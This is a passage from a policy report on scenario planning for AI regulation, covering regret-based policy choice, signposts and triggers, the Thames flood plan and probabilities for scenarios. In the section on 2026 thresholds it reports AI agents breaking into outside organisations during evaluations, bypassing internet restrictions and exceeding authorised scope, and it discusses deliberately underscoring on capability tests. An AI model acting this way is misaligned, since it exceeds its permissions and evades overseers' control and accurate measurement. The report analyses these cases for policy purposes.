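The fall from 16 to 0 depends on a strict standard that one researcher applied alone. In 30 of the 50 cases with an authority gap, the gap was the only outright failure. If a named role were enough, the number of cases that fail outright would drop from 50 to 20, although some of the other 30 might still lack a complete route. The study covers only public documents, so it may miss internal procedures or staff who would improvise sensibly. Its five universities are all in one state and cannot represent universities in general.

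The method would suit a draft licensing law, because officials need only the text and a series of increasingly difficult cases. They could start with a hospital AI system that drafts discharge letters, then consider one that discharges patients with a doctor's approval, and finally one that manages a ward overnight. In each case, they would check whether the law specifies who may suspend the system, on what grounds, and how the hospital can appeal. If the law covered the first two cases but not the third, they would know to write a clause for systems that manage a ward.

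### When the winning policy is the wrong one

All these tests turn judgments into scores or categories, and precise results can make the judgments look firmer than they are. Simulations have the same problem, because they replace a guess about how well strict licensing would perform with several guesses about developers, inspectors and accidents. These guesses may be easier to check one at a time, but somebody still has to decide how many delayed medicines are as bad as one serious accident. Lempert and colleagues partly avoid that decision by reporting results separately for measures that reflect different values.

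Officials can at least find out how wrong a score would have to be to change the result. In the three-future table, staged rules score 50 in a take-off. That score could fall almost to 30 before strict licensing had the lower maximum regret. The ranking is less secure after officials add the overnight jump, because raising the score of staged rules in that future from 10 to 25 would make them the preferred policy again.

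The result depends on which policies are listed, as well as on their scores. Suppose a complete moratorium on advanced AI is added to the original table, with scores of 0 in slow progress, 0 in continued progress and 100 in a take-off. Its maximum regret is 90, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best available score in a take-off to 100, which increases the regret of staged rules there from 20 to 50. Strict licensing now has the lowest maximum regret, at 40. An interest group that preferred strict licensing could therefore get it chosen by proposing a moratorium it did not want.

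Minimising maximum regret can also make officials too cautious, because it ignores how likely the worst future is. Savage knew that the rule could give unreasonable results when one improbable event had very large consequences. Suppose the overnight jump has a 1% chance, taken from the 10% for take-off. Strict licensing would reduce the maximum regret from 50 to 40, but its expected score would be about 55, compared with 71 for staged rules. If the 1% estimate is defensible, that is a large drop in expected score for a slightly better result in the worst case.

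Some decision-makers have good reasons to take more risk. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that an entrepreneur may care most about the few futures that offer an enormous gain. A minister who believes the country has one brief chance to build an AI industry might think the same way. The usual defence of robustness is that governments should be more careful with other people's safety than entrepreneurs are with their own money, but this is a moral position that simulations cannot settle.

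The choice of futures affects each test differently. Adding ten near copies of the take-off future would not change any policy's maximum regret, but it would greatly change the share of futures in which each policy did well. Adding a single extreme future can determine the maximum regret while barely changing the shares. Officials who report both figures are more likely to notice when a result depends on which futures they chose.

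The officials can also remove one future at a time and repeat the comparison. In the four-future example, strict licensing still wins if they remove slow progress, continued progress or take-off, but loses to staged rules if they remove the overnight jump. The officials would then know that the choice between them depends on whether capability could rise faster than the office can tighten its rules, and could focus on that question instead of arguing about all four futures.

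## How can a plan change as evidence arrives?

Staged rules, which tighten as AI systems become more capable, work only if officials notice each new level of capability in time to act on it. Assumption-based planning helps officials decide what to watch, and adaptive pathways help them work out their options in advance.

### Watching the assumptions behind a plan

RAND developed assumption-based planning for US Army planners who were looking up to 30 years ahead. These planners had been extrapolating trends to a most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, thought this reasonable during the Cold War but risky once the Soviet Union had collapsed. Their method starts from an existing plan:

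1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** These are beliefs about the future that would force a significant change of plan if they proved false.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the planning period.
3. **Choose signposts** that would show an assumption weakening.
4. **Define shaping actions**, which make the assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if that would be better).
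5. **Define hedging actions**, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

James Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps with the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, while joining a breakdown service is a hedging action because it helps only if the car breaks down.

For the second step, the RAND team needed experts to think beyond current trends. It asked them to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to guess the Army's new role after asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. The questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter, without requiring them to predict the answers. All 16 participants worked at RAND, some as visiting officers, so the range of views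 was probably narrow.

The licensing office could use the method like this:

- **Load-bearing assumption:** inspectors can test a system before its developer replaces it.
- **Signpost:** the average time between major releases.
- **Shaping action:** require developers to give three months' notice of a release.
- **Hedging action:** train staff at other regulators whom the office could borrow.

A signpost should be hard to misread and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues consider the assumption that the United States would remain the main keeper of world peace. One conflict handled by the United Nations instead would be some evidence against this assumption, but even seven might not settle it. Technological signposts are often clearer, because an army has to demonstrate a new weapon before fielding it.

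A signpost can also be a person. When Shell was considering an expensive platform in the Troll gas field, its plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended partly on an informal European limit of 35% on the Soviet share of the market. Shell's planners thought the limit might disappear if reformers came to power in Moscow, and they listed possible leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, tells this story but does not give details of how Shell responded.

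### Planning the next move in advance

Dewar's signposts include both the thing being watched and the level that matters. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) separates the two. Planners track a signpost, and when it reaches a set value, called a trigger, they begin an action they have already specified. Planners also estimate how long each policy will remain adequate. A policy reaches its tipping point when it stops meeting its objectives, and the date when that happens, called its "sell-by date", differs between scenarios.

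Planners draw the options like a metro map. Each policy is a line, its tipping point is the terminus, and stations mark where planners can switch to another policy. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Policies A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario, while B would need replacing after about five more years. Policy C would also last, except in one scenario that would force a switch to A, B or D. If A and D were expensive, C could be worth the risk, but only if planners kept the option to switch later.

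When decisions are tied to conditions, a new forecast also does not necessarily invalidate the plan. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) traces the Dutch version to frustration with plans that needed updating after each new set of climate scenarios. If a dyke is adequate until the sea has risen by half a metre, a new scenario changes only the date when that rise is expected.

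The licensing office could treat simple registration as adequate for as long as it can still get a harmful system withdrawn before serious damage occurs. That might be ten years in the Slow Burn scenario and one year in Take-Off. A policy that relies on withdrawal no longer works for a model once its developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

The 2024 review examined 238 papers, 167 of which included a case study, and found that practical use is growing, mostly in water management and agriculture. It also found that official guidance contains little about how to carry out adaptive plans. Some researchers complain that planning around thresholds produces only incremental changes. Haasnoot and colleagues reply that a severe enough test can show that the whole approach needs replacing, although planners would have to include one.

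### The Thames plan

London's plan for tidal flooding is designed to change as evidence arrives. The original 2012 plan was based on a sea level rise of 90 centimetres by 2100, but the Environment Agency could adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres (*Thames Estuary 2100*, 2016). *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes several pathways and a framework for switching between them. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten (*Taking an adaptive approach*).

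The first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives most of these dates:

| Step | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

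Sources give different reasons for starting the upstream work earlier. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at the rate the original plan had anticipated, but that more frequent use of the Barrier suggested an earlier date. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, as the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains, and higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the Barrier open for more tides. An agency statement in Farming News' *Thames Estuary 2100* instead cites accelerating sea level rise and better climate models. Both explanations could be partly true, because sea level rise can accelerate as the plan expected. But if Climate London is right, monitoring sea level alone would not have shown the need to start earlier.

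The Barrier decision moved for a different reason. The agency still wants the new defences working by 2070, but it now allows 30 years after the decision instead of 20, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning has to start between 2025 and 2030 to meet their unchanged 2040 deadline.

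Until then, the 2023 plan keeps every option for the Barrier open, and the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme* includes safeguarding land that future defences may need.

Officials cannot copy this timetable for AI without changing it. People have little reason to falsify measurements of the Thames, and the sea rises only a few centimetres between reviews. By contrast, AI time horizons would grow about 380-fold over five years if they doubled every seven months, and more than 30,000-fold if they doubled every four months.

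### Triggers for AI policy

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing AI policy. Their examples are AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume AGI is far off.

Large language models did the primary drafting of this RAND report, while people directed, checked and revised it. The two triggers are proposals with no source, but other claims need care. One table attributes evidence of small labour-market effects to *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, but another chapter lists a paper by the same economists, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, which looks like the more natural source.

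Both triggers also need sharper definitions. Finishing a two-week project half the time is a very different achievement from finishing it four times out of five. "Half of AI research" is even harder to define. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. Anthropic has passed 50% by the first measure but is about halfway there by the second. Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate who was leading.

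Sarma and colleagues would start different policies in response to different evidence. Security measures should follow a demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for workers can follow job losses and changes in wages. Support for research should continue regardless of anyone's timeline.

They later warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what it means when a system reaches one.

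*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies adopt "if-then" rules, under which certain capabilities or incidents automatically trigger independent review, tighter access or suspension. The article synthesizes other work and does not test the proposal.

The record Sarma and colleagues describe can support either side. Governments may have failed to respond because the milestones were poor guides to danger, or because nobody had committed them to anything. A sensible compromise is to automate the cheap, reversible steps. When a trigger is reached, the licensing office could be required to inspect a system within 30 days and publish its decision, but people who know the circumstances would still make that decision.

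### What happened at the thresholds in 2026

AI developers already set their own triggers in safety frameworks, which call for stronger protections when a system reaches a capability threshold, whether or not it is on sale. OpenAI's framework includes High and Critical levels. The company first treated a model as High for cyber capabilities in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

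On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. It kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model but did not stop the release.

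Incidents led OpenAI to pause work on its models more broadly. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, linked this to a wider pause covering all other training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

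Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Later that year, after its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anthropic still halted external cyber evaluations and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August.

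These events give some support to both Sarma and Xavier. Developers responded to circumstances that no threshold had described, which suggests that judgment is necessary. But a company that sets its own trigger can also change it, and competition makes that most tempting when a pause would be expensive. A government that relies on such triggers needs at least to require the company by law to report when it reaches or changes one.

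### Setting the trigger early enough

Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners can delay an action if they expect to learn that an assumption is failing early enough to finish the action before it fails. If no warning is likely and they could not act quickly enough after the failure, they should consider acting now.

Planners can identify a critical assumption and still run out of time to prepare for its failure. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that an unusually long boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to think about a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

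Laws are slow too. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, an AI law, in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028, about 18 months later. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, officials can calculate how far ahead to put the trigger:

**trigger level = level that needs a response ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)**

Over 18 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 6-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows about 23-fold. Suppose officials want audits running by the time AI systems can complete a two-week software project, or 80 hours of skilled human work. They would have to start preparing when the time horizon reached the following levels:

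| Lead time | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 44 hours | 28 hours |
| 18 months | 13 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 24 months | 7.4 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 36 months | 2.3 hours | 9 minutes |

At a 50% success rate, the best systems had passed both 18-month triggers by April 2026, before the Illinois law was signed. But at an 80% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February, well short of either trigger. On that stricter measure, the horizon would reach 80 hours in early 2028, about when the audits start, at the faster growth rate, or in late 2029 at the slower one.

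The lead time has to include the wait for a measurement. If officials measure the horizon every six months, a system could pass the trigger the day after a check. A law that takes 18 months therefore needs 24 months of lead time, which lowers the trigger to 7.4 hours or 1 hour 15 minutes. This is a good reason to follow Sarma and colleagues' recommendation to monitor several indicators continuously, since annual assessments could be too slow.

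The time available to change a plan can be short. Under its own thresholds, OpenAI went from its first High designation for cyber capabilities to its first Critical one in about seven months. If a governor had signed a law like Illinois's on the day of the High designation, the law's audits would still have been about 11 months away when the Critical designation came.

### False alarms, gamed tests and sudden jumps

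An early trigger is more likely to prove unnecessary. Suppose officials fear that the horizon will double every four months, so they start preparing when it reaches 3.5 hours. If it doubles every seven months instead, the inspectors will be ready more than a year too soon. If officials plan for seven-month doublings and the horizon doubles every four months, the inspectors will be nearly eight months late. Which error is worse depends on what a year of idle inspectors costs and how much damage could occur in eight months without them.

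Officials can reduce false alarms by waiting for several indicators to agree, but they will then miss more real changes. Suppose they have three independent indicators. Each has a 20% chance of giving a false alarm in a quiet year and a 70% chance of detecting a real acceleration:

| Rule for acting | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Any one indicator | 49% | 97% |
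| At least two indicators | 10% | 78% |

Officials could use both rules, requiring one indicator to reserve testing facilities and two to hire a large staff. But the calculation makes the second rule look better than it is, because real AI indicators are rarely independent. Three benchmarks that contain similar problems may all mislead officials in the same way.

Companies can also influence the indicators. Sarma and colleagues note that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. A model may also have seen test questions during training. In one study they cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on a well-known benchmark 57% of the time.

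Those examples involve inflated scores, but a company has an incentive to score low if a high score would bring stricter rules. It could test a system without its best tools, or give it too little computing time. An independent evaluator with access to the full system and a private set of questions would make this harder. Dewar and colleagues raise the same concern about military opponents who send false signals, and advise planners to prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent.

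An indicator helps little if capability jumps past its trigger. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 went from about 30% in July 2026 to 63% in early September, so a trigger at 50% would have given no advance warning of a system that scored 60%. Dewar and colleagues discuss the anti-tank weapons that surprised armies in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. They argue that planners should take some hedging actions immediately if the first clear sign of a change could be the damage it causes.

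### What has to be ready beforehand

Planning to adapt therefore still requires some early commitments. Sarma and colleagues make this point about unemployment: a government can wait for job losses before it pays out extra support, but it needs years to arrange the money, training programmes and portable benefits. The licensing office could divide its own measures in the same way, with rough guesses for the time each takes:

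| Measure | Time needed | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law that allows the office to suspend an unsafe system | 18 months | Now |
| Agree to borrow inspectors from other regulators | 3 months | Now, because the agreement costs little |
| Train a large permanent staff | 9 months | At an early trigger |
| Inspect every new release | A few days, once the law and staff are in place | At a later trigger |

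Doing too much in advance can be harmful. Sarma and colleagues warn that almost any precaution can look worthwhile when compared with a possible catastrophe. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open development and prevent useful research, a loss that nobody will be able to measure. These drawbacks apply much more to inspecting every release than to holding an unused power of suspension.

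A power that officials have never used can fail when they need it. They may not know whom to call, or a court may find that the law does not cover a system running abroad. The office could hold a yearly drill in which it issues a mock suspension order and measures how long the developer and its customers take to comply. If they take three weeks, the lead time should include those three weeks.

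## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The number of inspectors a government should train in advance depends partly on how likely rapid progress is. GO-Science's 2026 scenarios don't estimate this, because the team treated likelihood as out of scope. Many scenario planners would defend that choice, but people who have to spend money usually want at least a rough probability. The clearest version of this debate took place among climate researchers in 2001.

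### The dispute over emissions scenarios

In 2000, the IPCC published its emissions scenarios without assigning them likelihoods. Its next assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 if governments did nothing to limit climate change.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider thought policymakers could do little with such a range unless they knew how likely its parts were. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, repeat his analogy that telling a minister a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless without giving the probability. The IPCC (2007) summarises his other main argument, that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques experts use to control known biases.

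Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic had both worked on the scenarios, Nakicenovic as the team's leader. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues developed the case in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They accept probabilities for some physical quantities, such as how much the climate warms in response to greenhouse gases, which researchers can estimate from temperature records. They consider emissions different because emissions depend on technology, politics and economic growth, which influence one another and can change character from one century to the next. They also expect people to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their values, so an official probability might not settle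 much of the disagreement.

Schneider was right about what users do. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, found that nearly all later analyses of the IPCC's six scenarios from 1992 used only one or two of them. Most analyses of the 40 scenarios from 2000 used two or three. Users who choose a few scenarios are implicitly judging which futures deserve attention, but they don't have to defend that judgment.

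Other users calculated their own probabilities. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, found that warming near either end of the IPCC's range was very unlikely. This is partly because an extreme result requires several inputs to be extreme at once. If emissions and the climate's sensitivity each have a 10% chance of being very high, and the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both will be very high. But according to Ho and colleagues, Wigley and Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely.

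If all scenarios get equal weight, the probability of an outcome depends on how many scenarios the writers gave it, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. In the British set, two scenarios have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, which gives a take-off a 20% chance. With no change in AI itself, that chance would have been 33% if GO-Science had written two take-off scenarios, one with a system that conceals its goals and one without.

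Ho and colleagues asked 44 people who developed or used emissions scenarios to compare ranges of emissions for 2100 two at a time and say how much more likely one was than the other. Someone who thinks range A is twice as likely as B, and B three times as likely as C, has implicitly given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The experts clearly did not think all the ranges equally likely, but they disagreed widely about the probabilities. Supporters of attaching probabilities to scenarios can point to the opinions that the bare scenarios left out, and opponents can point to the disagreement that a single consensus figure would have hidden. The survey showed participants the ranges of existing scenarios while they answered, which may have anchored them.

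A policy decision can also change the probability it relies on. *Global-Change Scenarios* gives the example of analysts who leave out high emissions because they expect governments to cut them. Their results then persuade a government that it doesn't need to make cuts. Similarly, if ministers hear that serious accidents are unlikely, they might abolish the AI licensing office, even though accidents were unlikely because of its inspections. Any probability they use should therefore come with a statement of the policy it assumes.

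### Why five stories do not add up to 100%

Probabilities must add up to 100% only if exactly one of the listed outcomes will happen. GO-Science says that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive. Britain could have the cheap open-weight models of Open Frontier and the job losses of Transformation Economy at the same time, or go through Slow Burn until 2028 and then enter Take-Off. It would therefore not be a mistake to give each scenario a 30% chance of being broadly right, although the total is 150%.

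The set also has gaps, since it covers only five of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores. If a scenario counted as having happened only when all six scores matched, the chance of any of the five happening would probably be very small.

Granger Morgan, an engineer who studies uncertainty in energy policy, puts the general point in a diagram. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, draws a scenario as a single line through time and notes that probabilities can attach to regions but not to lines. Officials who wanted probabilities could define regions instead. They might ask how long a software task the best AI system will complete 80% of the time in January 2030:

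- less than a week of skilled human work;
- between a week and a year;
- more than a year.

Exactly one of these will be true (with a rule for ties), so the probabilities have to add up to 100%. But the regions leave out almost everything that made the stories useful, such as who owns the systems and who loses a job.

### How detail misleads

Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Readers could find every step believable, but the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. Longer stories do much worse:

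| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely even though it becomes less likely. The claim that an AI company will lose control of a system may sound far-fetched. It sounds more convincing if the reader is also told that the company was behind its rival, that the safety team had lost its budget, and that the test that would have caught the problem took six weeks. Each detail helps explain what happens next, but it is also one more thing that must happen for the whole scenario to come true.

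In 2008, Morgan and David Keith used this effect to argue against scenarios without probabilities. They argued that detailed storylines tend to make people overconfident instead of widening their view of the future. A vivid story seems more probable than it is and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to think of.

The second error, dismissing an outcome because one route to it is unlikely, matters just as much. If an outcome has four mutually exclusive routes and each has an 11% chance, the outcome has a 44% chance. The company in *AI 2027* could lose control of its system even if the theft of a model failed or the whole story ran two years late. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the scenario's steps and gets a tiny number therefore can't conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

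In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described tests of what scenario exercises do to experts' probabilities. Participants worked through detailed scenarios of how different futures could come about for Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and for Japan, and gave each future a probability. The futures were mutually exclusive, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercises they tended to add up to considerably more.

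For example, an expert might begin with a 25% chance that a country splits up and a 75% chance that it stays together. After imagining a bitter split, an amicable one and two ways of staying together, the same expert might give these four scenarios probabilities of 20%, 20%, 45% and 50%. These add up to 135%, even though each looks reasonable alone.

The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were more willing to take each story seriously, so they gave too much probability to too many of them. This is awkward for scenario planners, who want people to be open-minded. The stories may still have been useful, because a planner may want people to consider a future without asking how likely it is. The error also occurs outside scenario exercises. Ho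 and colleagues cite a study that found extreme cases of it among delegates to the 2015 Paris climate talks.

### Measuring surprise instead

In the mid-twentieth century, the British economist G. L. S. Shackle developed an alternative to probability called potential surprise. For each possible outcome, people rate how surprised they would be if it happened, given how they see the world now. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that this idea explains why scenario planners can reasonably do without probabilities.

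Suppose officials consider who will build the most capable AI system of 2030. They start with three possibilities, then realise that a group of universities might do it by pooling their computers. On an invented surprise scale from 0 to 10, their judgments might look like this:

| Builder | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 60% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
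| Chinese company | 25% | 22% | 0 | 0 |
| Government laboratory | 15% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Group of universities | Not considered | 10% | Not considered | 4 |

The first three can all have zero surprise because the officials know of nothing that would prevent any of them. Only one can happen, but none would be surprising, just as neither heads nor tails would surprise someone tossing a coin. The officials can add the universities without changing the other surprise scores, whereas probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to the universities would have to be taken from the others.

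Shackle thought this suited what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances they are made in and so can never be repeated. A country that passes its first AI licensing law, for example, can't run the same year again without it, so it can't count outcomes the way a gambler can count heads over a thousand coin tosses. For each policy, a decision-maker would identify the gain and the loss that most command attention because they are large and would not be very surprising, and then compare these pairs across policies.

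Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, that his theory and Shell's scenarios had an "essential unity". Jefferson later explained that Shell attached no probabilities to its scenarios in the 1970s because participants concentrated on the numbers and lost interest in examining futures that seemed unlikely but could be very damaging.

Derbyshire thinks Shackle's arguments can settle the debate in favour of plausibility, but they seem too weak to do so. People who use probabilities can reserve some probability for outcomes they haven't thought of. Shackle objected that this only admits the list of outcomes is incomplete, and that they would still have to adjust their numbers when a new possibility appeared. But forecasters should revise their numbers when they learn something new.

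Surprise scores also lose information. Most people would bet on an American company over a government laboratory, but both have a score of zero. The scores are also hard to check afterwards. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events, about 20 should happen, whereas a surprise score of 4 implies no particular number. Potential surprise is a good way to stop a team from discarding odd futures too early, but a finance ministry can't use it to decide how much to spend preparing for them.

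### Asking for surprising values

In the standard two-axis method, planners describe two extreme but plausible outcomes for each driving force. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, propose asking for surprising outcomes instead. They suspected that people judge plausibility from past experience, much as they judge probability, so the usual instruction would not broaden planners' thinking.

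They tested this on 264 people with university degrees, recruited online. Each participant saw diagrams of the forces that influence COVID-19 deaths in England and British house prices, together with a recent figure for each (£264,244 for houses). The researchers then asked for a high and a low value some months ahead. Depending on the group, they asked for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values.

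The gap between the high and low house prices averaged roughly £193,000 in the "surprising" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £76,000 in the "probable" group. Changing one word to "surprising" therefore more than doubled the range. The paper's abstract reports no significant difference between "plausible" and "probable", but the detailed results include a small one in the house-price range.

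The results for COVID-19 are much less convincing. The "surprising" group had the widest range overall, but a few enormous guesses seem to account for much of this. Among participants who saw a more complex diagram, the average range was slightly narrower for "surprising" (10,120 deaths) than for "plausible" (10,739).

The experiment did not test whether the new values were more accurate, so the wider range is not necessarily better. The participants were also not experts, and they worked alone for about 20 minutes, while a real exercise can last several days. Still, changing a word is easy, so the licensing team could ask for a surprisingly short time between major AI releases and check whether its law would still work.

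Widening the range that scenarios cover can also be safer than adding one dramatic scenario. *Global-Change Scenarios* discusses whether coastal planners should have a scenario in which an ice sheet collapses and the sea rises five metres this century. The consequences would be enormous, but users may overestimate its probability because the story is vivid or because they assume the writers thought it likely. If there are many such possibilities, including only one also encourages users to forget the rest. In that case, *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests that it may be better to make every scenario somewhat more extreme.

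### Forecasts tied to scenarios

Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the two approaches in a 2020 article for Foreign Affairs, *A Better Crystal Ball*. Planners first write scenarios without worrying about likelihood. They then look for events in the next year or two that would suggest which way the world is heading, turn them into precise questions, and ask skilled forecasters for probabilities. Planners use the scenarios to decide which questions are worth asking, and they can score the forecasters once the outcomes are known.

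The licensing office might ask, "Will two leading AI companies report before July 2027 that AI systems do most of their research without supervision?" Suppose officials think a take-off by 2030 has a 10% chance. They also think the answer would be yes in 80% of the futures that lead to a take-off and in 20% of the others. They should then raise their estimate from 10% to about 31% if the answer is yes, and lower it to about 3% if the answer is no. If a yes were equally likely in both kinds of future, the answer would not change their estimate.

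Forecasts can also give earlier warning than the triggers of an adaptive plan. If forecasters raise the chance that AI will reach a trigger within 18 months from 10% to 50%, officials can start on a law that takes 18 months to pass. One question is rarely enough, though, because companies may define a term such as "most of their research" to suit themselves. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore recommend clusters of questions.

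In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked a panel of experts to assign probabilities to whole AI scenarios. The scenarios described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. On average, the experts gave slow progress a little more than a 25% chance, moderate progress about 50% and rapid progress somewhat under 25%.

The descriptions are detailed, so none is likely to come true exactly. The institute therefore asked which would be the closest match, so that every possible future would fall under one of the three. But it asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. An answer of 25% for rapid progress could mean a one-in-four chance that the whole panel will choose it, or near certainty that a quarter of the panel will. Readers who treat the figures as the probability of each scenario are making an extra assumption.

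### Which decisions need a number

Morgan suggests working backwards from the decision. Planners first ask whether a different prediction would change what they do, and they can stop predicting if it wouldn't. If it would, they ask whether anyone can make a prediction precise enough to be useful. If nobody can, they look for a robust policy or one they can carry out in stages.

Several of the licensing office's decisions pass the first test easily. For example, officials would sign the cheap agreement to borrow inspectors whether they put the chance of a take-off at 2% or 40%.

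Other decisions only require knowing whether a probability is above or below a threshold. The invented scores from the comparison of light rules, strict licensing and staged rules give an example, with the chance of continued progress held at 30%. Light rules have the best expected score if the chance of a take-off is below about 12%, staged rules are best between 12% and 46%, and strict licensing is best above that. An expert who puts the chance at 15% and one who puts it at 40% disagree strongly about AI, but both would choose staged rules. Lempert and colleagues recommend using probabilities in roughly this way, at the end of an analysis, as the RAND team did with its Safety Valve policy.

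Probabilities are much harder to avoid when officials have to decide how much protection to buy. Suppose backup staff for hospitals cost £20 million a year and would prevent a loss of £500 million if the main AI system failed. On cost alone, they are worth hiring if the chance of failure is above 4% a year. A ministry that refuses to estimate that chance will still either hire the staff or not, and so act as if it were above or below 4%. Dividing one budget between AI accidents, floods and pandemics also involves implicit judgements about how likely each is.

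The hardest cases are when a large expense depends on a small probability. Engineers often design flood defences to fail no more than about once in a hundred years. As Ho and colleagues point out, the right height then depends on the most extreme sea-level projections, which can depend on the most extreme emissions. Leaving those emissions out because nobody can agree on their probability would make the wall too low, but any probability assigned to them will rest on little evidence. Engineers can at least give a range of probabilities, find the height that each would require, and build foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later.

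## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

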